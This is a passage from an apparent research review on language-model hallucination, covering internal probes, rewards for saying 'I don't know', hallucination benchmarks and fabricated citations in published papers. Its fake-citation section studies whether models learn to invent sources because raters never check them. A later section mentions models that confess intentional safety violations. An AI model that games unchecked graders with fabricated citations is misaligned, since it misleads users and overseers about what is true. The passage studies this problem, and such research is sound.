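So the model carries a strong internal sign when it has nothing to recall, and almost none when it recalls the wrong thing. Training could use the strong sign, but the version of Llama that learned to refuse 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated errors also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

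Some of the contrast comes from the method itself, which defines associated errors as those that depend on the subject as heavily as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that associated errors also look like correct answers on measures they didn't use for sorting. These errors were a minority overall, but made up about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, which people are more likely to ask about. Associated errors resemble the errors that Hu and colleagues found when a model chose a scientist with a strong but misleading association.

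Probes for truthfulness also work in some cases and fail in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested them on Llama 3.3 70B, one of the larger models in this research. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and transferred well among five types of truth, but they failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every kind at once did well on all of them, so a general direction for truth seems to exist, but researchers may need examples of each kind of falsehood to find it. *HACK* (2025) found that probes for errors on facts a model knows lost less than 5% of their performance when the prompt setting changed, though this is an easier test than a new kind of falsehood.

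A model may also contain part of the right answer when it gives a wrong one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked models with up to 14 billion parameters 500 questions about facts of varying popularity. When a model failed, they tried to identify the first token of the correct answer from its middle layers, choosing between that token and up to eight plausible alternatives. In their eight main models, a trained probe succeeded in 27–31% of failures. A control probe trained on random labels succeeded in 10–15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine candidates.

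Raising the final score of the correct token to the level typical of successful answers made the models start correctly in 83–92% of the cases they had failed, but only 31–38% of the full answers were right. The adjustment also requires knowing the answer in advance. Traces of a correct answer therefore show that some errors aren't simple gaps in knowledge, but these traces don't give the model a usable warning.

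### How much of the mechanism is known

Researchers now partly understand what happens inside a model when it hallucinates about unfamiliar names. They have found features in Claude, Gemma and Llama that respond to such names, and changing those features made refusals appear or disappear. For unanswerable questions, Nguyen and colleagues have located components that affect whether the model answers, but their explanation of why it answers anyway doesn't fit the results of all their own interventions. For false answers based on a real association, researchers can describe the process that produces the error but haven't found a reliable sign that the model could use to detect it.

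Most of these models have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and outside researchers can't inspect the hidden states of the leading commercial models. Kazei's comparison suggests that size may matter less than training, so a circuit found in one company's model may not exist in another's.

There is some direct evidence that training can use internal signals. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used features associated with factuality to reward Gemma 3 12B during reinforcement learning. The resulting model was 58% less likely to hallucinate and did as well as before on standard benchmarks. But the 58% figure is for the model running with the probes that read these features, so it doesn't show how much the model improved on its own.

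A decisive experiment would use a model trained on text that researchers control, as Miao and Kearns did on a small scale. The researchers would then know which facts the text omitted, which it stated only once, and which competed with a more common association. They could train a detector on some kinds of fact, such as birthdays, and test it unchanged on others, such as employers. The detector would provide evidence of self-knowledge only if it outperformed both a classifier given only the question and a probe on another model given the same question and answer.

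They would then strengthen the detected signal without consulting the answers, keeping it within levels it reaches naturally. If wrong answers turned into "I don't know" while correct ones remained, and the trade-off was better than any change of threshold could achieve, the model would have had a usable sign that it had not been using. If the detector did no better than the question-only classifier, training would have little to exploit.

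On present evidence, the test would most likely succeed on omitted facts and fail on competing associations. If so, better control would prevent many invented birthdays but not errors such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, which would need better knowledge or an outside check. Only a developer could repeat the test on a leading commercial model.

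## Does rewarding "I don't know" reduce hallucinations?

If hallucinations persist because of how models are graded, as Kalai and colleagues argue, changing the grades during training should reduce them. Several teams tried this in 2025 and 2026, mostly on open models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. Errors usually fell, but that alone doesn't show that the models got better at recognizing their errors. They may just have become more cautious, in which case they will also withhold many correct answers.

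### Separating abstentions from errors

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *TruthRL*. They trained two versions each of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. One version earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other had the same scoring, except that "I don't know" earned 0.

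The training used GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and reinforces the better ones. If a group contains only errors and abstentions, the two-way reward scores them all the same, so the model learns nothing from it. The three-way reward scores the abstentions higher. If the group also contains a correct answer, the three-way reward tends to push the model away from abstaining. It therefore encourages abstention on questions the model always gets wrong and discourages it on questions the model can sometimes answer.

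The results below are averages over CRAG and three question sets that the models had not trained on. The models had no documents to consult. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before this training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Llama, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, before this training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
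| Qwen, two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-way reward eliminated abstention and increased errors, as the grading account predicts. With the three-way reward, Llama made 43 fewer errors per 100 questions than with the two-way reward and gave 6 fewer correct answers. Declining the same number of questions at random would have lost it about 18 correct answers, so Llama was much better than chance at declining questions it would have got wrong. Qwen lost a larger share of its correct answers, about a third.

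The effect also carried over to school math problems. The model's error rate on the GSM8K benchmark fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. Wei and colleagues also tried teaching the model to abstain by example, using "I don't know" as the right answer to every question it had failed in 256 attempts. That model declined to answer 91% of the GSM8K problems.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

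With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, answering pays only if the model has a better than even chance of being right, as *TIAR* (2026) points out. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty for an error, λ, which moves that threshold to λ/(1+λ). They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5 4B on hard competition math problems:

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Declined |
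|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | 91% | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The first step nearly halved the errors and lost only one correct answer per 100 questions. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removed another 3.5 errors per 100 questions but lost about 25 correct answers. This is roughly what the reward should produce, because at a penalty of 10 a model scores better on average by declining even a question it has an 85% chance of getting right. Mohamadi and colleagues found a similar trade-off on medical questions, including on a medical test the models had not been trained on.

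Small changes in the reward can also make training collapse. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a reward of 0.05 for refusing led a search agent to refuse 99.9% of the time. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter Granite model went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining as the reward for "I don't know" rose from −0.5 to 0.3. The larger Qwen 3 4B did better at 0.3. Its errors on multiple-choice medical questions fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, though it declined to answer 41% of them. On open-ended questions, the method failed because the model said "I don't know" so rarely that training had almost nothing to reinforce.

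*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that a penalty can switch a model between answering and declining with little regard for its chance of success. Qwen2.5 1.5B was trained on GSM8K with a range of error penalties. The model initially solved about 70% of the problems, so answering everything and declining everything would be equally rewarding at a penalty of 2.34. Below this break-even penalty, the model kept answering, even on most of the problems where its chance of success was too low to justify an attempt. At four times the break-even penalty, it declined even problems it had always solved. At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, it was somewhat selective. Among new problems, it declined 11% of those it had previously solved in at most five of eight attempts and 1% of the others.

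Training a model to say "I don't know" is easier when the question can't be answered at all. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to refuse such questions and explain what was missing. It matched or beat much larger models.

### One model for every threshold

Kalai and colleagues want a single model that follows whatever confidence target the user states. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by putting the penalty in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across their separately trained models.

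Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, had even less success. They used Kalai and colleagues' wording and penalties, with a random target for each training question. Their model, Qwen3 4B, became more cautious overall, but its caution did not vary with the target. It declined too many questions even when the target was zero and wrong answers carried no penalty.

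He, He and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the training method, GRPO, in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two abstentions and six errors, each abstention therefore scores 1.73 and each error −0.58, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. Most groups contain at most two different rewards, so the model almost never learns that errors are penalized more at a higher confidence target.

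He and colleagues removed the division. They also shrank all the rewards at high targets as training went on, so that a few very large penalties wouldn't dominate. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks, including science questions and obscure facts. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%.

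So one model can learn to adjust its caution to the target, which removes an important practical objection to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. But if this model had followed a target of 0.9 properly, at least 90% of its answers would have been right, and the actual share was well below that.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, let the model answer every question but made it state its confidence, q, from 0 to 1. The reward was

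reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p, which earns p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other ways of scoring confidence would remove this second incentive. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score about −0.19 on average. The model would score higher, at zero, by giving an answer certain to be wrong with 0% confidence.

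Wu and colleagues show that this reward equals the average of a rescaled version of the confidence-target reward over every threshold from 0 to 1.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They then tested the model on six other question sets covering trivia, science, math and common sense.

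| | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Other tasks, before training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Other tasks, reward for correctness only | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Other tasks, reward for correctness and confidence | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The new reward made stated confidence much more informative with almost no loss of accuracy. It didn't reduce the number of wrong answers on HotpotQA, so it reduced hallucination there only if hallucination means confident error. The benefit carried over to unfamiliar tasks, though calibration error on them was still large. When Damani and colleagues trained on math instead, AUROC on other tasks rose only from 0.52 to 0.60.

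Wu and colleagues used the same kind of reward to train Qwen3 4B on math. On obscure facts from SimpleQA, the model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. A model that gets nearly everything wrong can be well calibrated just by always reporting very low confidence, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

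### Incentives in the prompt

Changing a prompt takes much less compute than retraining a model. *I-CALM*, from April 2026, uses a prompt that tells a model that a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.4, which makes answering worthwhile only above 70% confidence. The prompt also asks for a confidence figure and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, a second prompt forces the model to guess, which shows whether it was right to abstain.

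On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts, the prompt cut GPT-5 mini's errors from about 52 to 20 per 100 questions, but it also cut correct answers from about 45 to 36. The model declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. Withholding the same number of answers based only on the model's stated confidence worked slightly better, removing 66% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. But the full prompt worked better than that method for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B.

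Simply inviting the models to say "I don't know" had erratic effects. GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of the questions, and Llama 0.2%. Across 15 combinations of models and question sets, the announced reward for abstaining had the largest effect, and asking models to state their confidence as a number kept them from abstaining indiscriminately.

Mohamadi and colleagues got a very different result when they told 11 leading models of the time that wrong answers would be penalized. Even with a penalty of 100 points per error, the models typically declined to answer less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The questions covered math, medicine and science, and most required reasoning. Models may be better at detecting an unfamiliar name than a mistake in their own calculations. The prompts and models also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered most.

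### The fake-citation study

These experiments show that new rewards can reduce errors, but not that existing rewards caused the errors in released models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examined whether they did, using predictions registered in advance. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. A rater who never checks references will give a fake citation as much credit as a real one, so training on such ratings could teach a model to invent citations.

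Naboulsi wrote 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine, divided equally among three kinds:

- Well known: the relevant sources exist and other works cite them often.
- Obscure but real: a source exists, but it has only 2 to 49 citations, so a model probably doesn't remember it.
- Unanswerable: no such source exists.

The obscure questions help test whether models invent sources only because they can't recall real ones, or also because of incentives from post-training. A model can't recall a source for either an obscure question or an unanswerable one, so Naboulsi reasoned that it should behave similarly on both if inability were the whole explanation. If incentives also mattered, post-training should increase fabrication most on the obscure questions, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest.

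Finding no difference between the two cases would be only weak evidence against the incentive account, because a reward for unchecked citations could increase fabrication in both. A model without the relevant information should answer "I don't know" in either case, and a rater who never checks citations would reward a fabricated one equally in both.

The main analysis covered 12 versions of open models, consisting of three base models and three successive stages of post-training for each. Naboulsi ran four tests:

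| Test | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of post-training | Fabrication rises most on obscure questions | Not supported: it rose from 5% to 57% on these, but not distinctly more than on well-known ones |
| Changes to the prompt | Asking for citations increases fabrication more after post-training | Supported: up from 34% to 74% in post-trained models, down from 9% to 1% in base models |
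| Hidden states | A probe can tell fake citations from real ones | Mixed: AUROC of 0.43 for a general truthfulness probe, 0.89 for one trained on citations |
| A naive judge | A judge that never checks sources prefers post-trained answers | Supported: it preferred them 86% of the time |

In the first test, most of the increase came in the first stage of post-training, in which models imitate example answers and earn no rewards. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times the base model's after that stage, and 17 times after each of the next two. Rewards in the final stage therefore can't explain most of the increase. Base models also cited very little, so their low fabrication rate isn't a sign of greater honesty. One base model included citations in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% after post-training.

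The prompt test is the strongest evidence for the incentive account. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources produced fabrication in only about 45% of the post-trained models' answers, so length doesn't explain the effect. But instruction-following might explain it. A model that has learned to do what users ask will supply citations on request and make some up if it can't recall real ones, even if no rater rewarded fake citations. The contrast with base models also weakened when Naboulsi added three more models. One of them was the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72% when it was asked for citations.

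The naive judge compared answers only by their number of citations and by how plausible the citations' format, authors and venues looked. When two answers had the same number of citations, its preference for the post-trained one almost disappeared (it chose that answer 52% of the time). A reward based on such features would therefore be higher for models that cite more, whether or not the sources exist. This makes the incentive account plausible, but it doesn't show that any developer used such a reward.

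The probe test doesn't show which account is right, because a model could contain a sign of fabrication whatever caused it to fabricate. The test also used an 8-billion-parameter model instead of the 70-billion-parameter one Naboulsi had planned to use.

The fabrication rates are rough, but the differences between conditions are more reliable. Naboulsi used an automated judge that flagged 78% of the citations a human had identified as fake, and about a fifth of the citations it flagged were real. All the human labels came from one person.

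Naboulsi answers the title question "possibly, but not proven". Proof would require changing only the reward during training. Wei and colleagues did this for short factual answers, but nobody in these studies has done it for citations.

### Training models to confess

Another approach is to reward a model for admitting afterwards that it did something wrong. Yona and colleagues base part of their case on an experiment by Joglekar and colleagues (2025) that tried this. According to Yona and colleagues, the models learned to confess intentional safety violations but not hallucinations.

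If that is right, we shouldn't expect general honesty training to fix hallucinations. But models could still have an internal signal of their hallucinations even if the training doesn't transfer. Naboulsi's general truthfulness probe also failed completely on fake citations, yet a probe trained on citations found a strong signal in the same model. Similarly, a model trained to confess rule-breaking may need separate training before it can report doubtful facts. Damani and colleagues found that such training can work to some extent.

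### The argument for abstention as a common remedy

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) makes a broader case for rewarding abstention by combining three results. Yin and colleagues found that training a model to reason better also made it more likely to invent or misuse software tools, even when the training consisted only of school math problems. Suleymanov and colleagues had models revise passages that revealed sensitive information. GPT-5 rewrote them usefully, while smaller models cut 50–73% of the text. The third result is Bastounis and colleagues' theorem on consistent reasoning. The paper proposes calibrated abstention as a common remedy, meaning that a model declines when its confidence is too low.

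The first result fits this argument well. The second fits less well because a rule led those models to withhold information they had. The paper itself treats this as different from refusing for lack of knowledge.

The paper says its argument would be refuted by a method that involves no form of abstention and fixes three problems at once: invented tool use, the smaller models' destructive cutting, and the loss of abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found after reasoning training. Naming such a condition is good practice, but this one is almost impossible to meet. The third problem is that models abstain too little, so any method that fixed it would make them abstain more. A method that fixed only the first two without abstention would still be evidence against the argument, but it wouldn't meet the condition.

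The paper proposes four changes to benchmarks: scoring abstentions separately from errors, publishing abstention rates, comparing models of similar ability, and always measuring calibration. It describes benchmark reform as necessary but not sufficient. The training experiments suggest that "necessary" is too strong technically, because several teams reduced errors without any change to public leaderboards. Reform may still be necessary commercially if developers won't release a model that scores lower on accuracy.

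### Better self-knowledge or fewer answers?

Llama's results in *TruthRL* show that new rewards do more than make models decline at random. But the results don't establish that the rewards make a model better at telling which questions it can answer correctly, because the model may have had the information to do this before training and not used it.

Damani and colleagues' results suggest that much of the improvement came from training the model to report information it already had. After training for correctness alone, the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.50). But the probability it assigned to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 that stated confidence reached under the new reward. On unfamiliar tasks, however, stated confidence after the new training did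 better than the correctness-trained model's answer probabilities (0.68 against 0.60), which may be a real gain in self-knowledge.

Stricter rewards also have a limit, because they can reduce correct answers more than errors. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 in a version of Llama that could consult documents, errors fell by another 3.6 per 100 questions, but correct answers fell by 6.1.

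To distinguish better self-knowledge from greater caution, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same questions, one with a two-way reward and one with a three-way reward. They would test both on new subjects and force a guess after every abstention, as *I-CALM* does. They would then withhold the two-way model's least confident answers, judging confidence by the best signal from its answer probabilities or hidden states, until it had declined as many questions as the three-way model. They would compare the models only on questions where both gave the same forced answer, so that a difference in knowledge couldn't affect the result.

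If the three-way model still kept more correct answers and made fewer errors, the reward would have improved its ability to tell its correct answers from its errors. If the two did equally well, the reward would only have taught the model to act on a signal it already had. That would still be useful, because users would get fewer false answers without anyone inspecting the model. But it would leave the errors that the signal misses, and a larger reward for "I don't know" could remove those only by making the model withhold more correct answers.

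## Are hallucinations declining in released models?

In June 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he thought the company would get the hallucination problem to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that people would then stop talking about it. Matt O'Brien (2023) reported less hopeful views alongside Altman's in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’*. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the problem "isn't fixable", and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that models designed to predict the next word would get it wrong at some rate.

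The two years in Altman's forecast ended in mid-2025, shortly after OpenAI released o3, which got about half of SimpleQA's obscure questions wrong. His date was too optimistic, at least for questions of this kind, and people were still talking about hallucinations.

Bender expected that models tuned to be right more often would still fail, probably on obscure topics where readers were less likely to notice. Invented birthdays and citations fit that prediction well. But she also said that language models only make things up, so anything they get right is right "by chance". That is hard to reconcile with the results of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which in October 2026 left about half the questions in a difficult test unanswered and got about 96% of the rest right.

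### What AA-Omniscience measures

That test was AA-Omniscience, made by Artificial Analysis. Its first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. If *a* is a model's accuracy and *h* is its hallucination rate in the firm's sense (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly), then

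net score = 100 × [a − h(1 − a)]

Any two of these figures give the third, which helps because Artificial Analysis' announcements often include only two.

*AA-Omniscience* reports that when its test came out, most models got more questions wrong than right. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to greater knowledge, since Gemini's accuracy was 14 percentage points above that of Grok 4, previously the most accurate model.

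In October 2026 Artificial Analysis switched to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised any that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table shows results for four models on this version. "Max" and "high" are effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score | Hallucination rate |
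|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | 4% |

The net scores, accuracies and hallucination rates come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and, for Fable, from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, except for Opus's accuracy and Fable's hallucination rate. Those two figures and the third and fourth columns follow from the formula.

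OpenAI's newest models guess about as readily as Anthropic's. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. It ranks Astra second in accuracy, behind Fable, so Astra must get about 65% to 79% of the questions right and about 12% to 21% wrong.

The models with the highest hallucination rates in the table are also the most accurate. Fable failed to get 21 of every 100 questions right, and its 57% rate means it answered about 12 of those 21 incorrectly. Gemini 3 Flash, an older Google model, had a rate of 91% but was among the most accurate models of its day, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*.

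A low hallucination rate can also come from reluctance to answer. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on a late leaderboard for the first version, but it is a tiny model that could not have known much about 42 professional topics. Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, combines a low rate with 48% accuracy.

Which model is best depends on how much harm an error does. The net score takes one point off for an error, as a confidence target of 50% would. Targets of 75% and 90% would take off 3 and 9 points. Applying those penalties to the results above gives these scores per 100 questions:

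| Penalty for an error | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Carbon | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 65 | 58 | 48 |
| 1 | 67 | 48 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 43 | 13 | 44 | 42 |
| 9 | −29 | −91 | 16 | 29 |

Fable wins easily when the penalty for errors is low. At a penalty of 3, its score is too close to those of the two Gemini models to rank them, because the published figures are rounded. At 9, Argon wins, and both Claude models would score higher if they answered no questions. The Claude models might guess less if told about the penalty, so the bottom rows show their default behavior rather than the best they could do.

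### Trends within each company

Artificial Analysis warns that a difference between a model's results on the two versions of the test should not be read as a change in the model. Most models have lower net scores on version 1.1 because the easy questions were removed. Argon's results improved instead. Its hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4%, while that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went from 51% to 50%. One likely reason is that the old version contained faulty questions. If a model seldom guesses, answers that the grader wrongly marks as errors can make up a large share of its recorded errors.

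The fairest comparison of older and newer models therefore uses the first version throughout:

| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63% | 19% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 50% | 8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 73% |

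OpenAI's progress on hallucinations was sudden. GPT-5.6 Sol answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5.5 but made just as many errors, because it almost always guessed when it didn't have the answer. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made half as many errors as GPT-5.6 Sol and answered 4 more questions in every 100 correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that, for some other models, reducing the hallucination rate has also reduced accuracy.

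The rate has since risen again. On version 1.1 it was 50% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model could still make fewer mistakes overall if it knows the answers to enough additional questions, because it would have fewer left to guess on.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's Argon made about 14 fewer errors per 100 questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out more than seven months earlier. But Argon also got 5 fewer questions right, even though it was far stronger on the firm's overall index. Gemini 4 Carbon, announced four weeks after Argon, reversed the drop in correct answers. On version 1.1, it got 10 more questions per 100 right than Argon and only about 3 more wrong.

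Anthropic's gains look more like growth in knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus led the original ranking with a score of 4.8. Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 26, and Fable 5.1 reached 43 while still guessing on nearly three-quarters of the questions it didn't get right. Fable 5.2 had a net score of 67 on the newer version of the benchmark. Most models score lower on that version, so easier questions are unlikely to explain the jump.

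These gains are also unlikely to come from leaked questions. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions, so a developer could have trained a model on them. In October 2026, the firm compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

Errors on this test have fallen substantially at OpenAI and Google within a year, and the best net score has risen from 4.8 to 67. But at the time of these tests, Google had made Argon and Carbon available only to selected users, so the lowest error rates did not apply to the models most people were using.

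### How far developers can choose

The gap between 4% and 59% is too wide to be explained by any limit that all language models share. The rates differ widely even among companies with similar technology and models with overlapping levels of knowledge.

A single model's hallucination rate can also vary with its reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Extra reasoning may make the model more likely to commit to an answer, as Kirichenko and colleagues found when they compared reasoning models with ordinary assistants. Part of the difference could also come from questions the model gets right only at high effort, because correct answers are excluded from the rate's denominator.

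On the first version of the test, GPT-6 Astra and Argon had almost identical net scores, 43 and 42. Astra attempted about 24 more questions in every 100 than Argon, and got 13 more right and 11 more wrong. If the two models knew roughly the same things, Astra was answering questions it had only a slightly better than even chance of getting right, and Argon was declining them. Neither policy is a mistake when the penalty for each wrong answer is one point.

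This is good evidence that developers can set how often a model guesses, but much weaker evidence that models can distinguish questions they would get right from those they would get wrong. AA-Omniscience doesn't make a model guess after it declines, so the results don't show how many of Argon's 50 unanswered questions it would have got right. Argon made about two-thirds fewer errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro and gave only 9% fewer correct answers, a far better trade-off than Yona and colleagues' simulation would suggest. But Argon is newer and may have learned many facts that Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked. In that case, it withheld more than 9% of the correct answers it could have given, and its extra knowledge made up for some of them.

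The results also can't show how Google lowered the rate, because the test records only replies. A new training reward, different examples in post-training or a hidden instruction to be careful could each produce the same results.

Developers' own reports don't always fill the gap. OpenAI reported results for GPT-6 Astra on an internal hallucination benchmark, but two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the model's system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. The company's announcement also used the best score at any effort setting. Carbon's rate nearly tripled between two settings, so readers need to know which setting OpenAI used and whether the accuracy figure comes from the same run.

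Leaderboards may now give developers a reason to prefer cautious models. Artificial Analysis credited Argon's rise on its Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations, so a widely quoted ranking rewarded a model for declining to answer, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. This doesn't prove that Google changed its training to improve its ranking.

The current version of that index has an odd side effect, though. It doesn't use the net score. It gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the share of non-correct responses that aren't wrong a weight of 5%. Fable 5.2, with 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 declined, earns

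10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04 points

If it instead got one of the declined questions right, it would earn

10 × 0.80 + 5 × (1 − 12/20) = 10.00 points

Giving one more correct answer would slightly lower the model's score, because there would be fewer non-correct responses and the 12 errors would make up a larger share of them. A confidence target doesn't have this flaw, since each question adds or subtracts a fixed number of points whatever the model does on the others.

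### What search changes

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall, but many chatbots can now look things up. Search should help most with rare facts, because a single page that gives an obscure person's birthday is enough to answer a question about it, even if the model can't recall the date.

Web search helps only if the model uses it. Suppose each model in the first table searched whenever it would otherwise have declined to answer, and always found the right answer. Argon would then get 98 of every 100 questions right and 2 wrong. Opus 5.5, which answers more questions correctly without search, would get about 83 right and 17 wrong, because it would still give its wrong answers without searching. Real systems don't follow such a simple rule, and a developer could make a model search before every factual answer, though this would take more time and money. But the example supports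 Yona and colleagues' view that a model needs to recognize its own uncertainty even when it has access to the web.

A model can also misread a source it has found or repeat the source's mistakes. Artificial Analysis runs a test of legal work, developed with the legal AI company Harvey, in which models draft documents from supplied case files. It has 120 tasks from 24 areas of law. The latest version checks every draft against the files, and a draft that meets all the other requirements gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Harvey and Artificial Analysis probably added this check because giving a model the right documents isn't enough to keep it accurate.

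### Short questions and ordinary work

Legal drafts are closer to what many people use AI for than isolated questions about obscure facts. The error rates in AA-Omniscience are in one sense too high to describe everyday use, because its designers remove questions that most models can answer. Someone who asks for help with a letter, or for the capital of France, will see errors far less often than those rates.

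In another sense they are too low, because each question in the test has one short answer, whereas a report may contain dozens of claims, and one false claim can spoil it. Gemini 4 Carbon is right on about 93% of the questions it attempts. If its errors were independent, a document with 20 claims of the same difficulty would be free of errors only about 22% of the time. For Argon the figure would be about 42%. Most claims in a real document are easier than the test questions, but users who rely on AI for specialist work may ask for many that are at least as hard.

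The average also hides differences between subjects. In the original results, the leading models in the six domains came from three different companies, and Artificial Analysis advised choosing a model by subject rather than by overall score. A lawyer can't assume that the model with the best overall score is the most reliable on law.

### Invented citations in published papers

Few everyday hallucinations leave a record that outsiders can check, but fabricated academic references do, because a paper with a given title either exists or doesn't. preLights' *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) describes a study in which Zhenyue Zhao, Yihe Wang and colleagues looked for references to nonexistent titles in arXiv, bioRxiv, the Social Science Research Network and PubMed Central. The first three are collections of preprints and working papers, while PubMed Central includes peer-reviewed articles.

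Some references matched no known title long before chatbots existed, so Zhao and colleagues estimated this background level and counted only the excess. The excess began to grow in mid-2024, and they put the total for 2025 at 146,932 hallucinated citations, or about 400 a day.

The true number of citation errors is probably higher, since the method finds only titles that don't exist. It misses citations that credit real papers with claims that aren't in them, which readers would also find harder to spot.

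The number of fake citations can rise even while models improve on tests, if the use of AI grows fast enough. The total depends on how many people write with AI and how many of them check the references, as well as on how often a model invents one. Papers also appear months after they are written, so the figures for 2025 largely reflect models from before the sharp falls at OpenAI and Google in the autumn of 2026.

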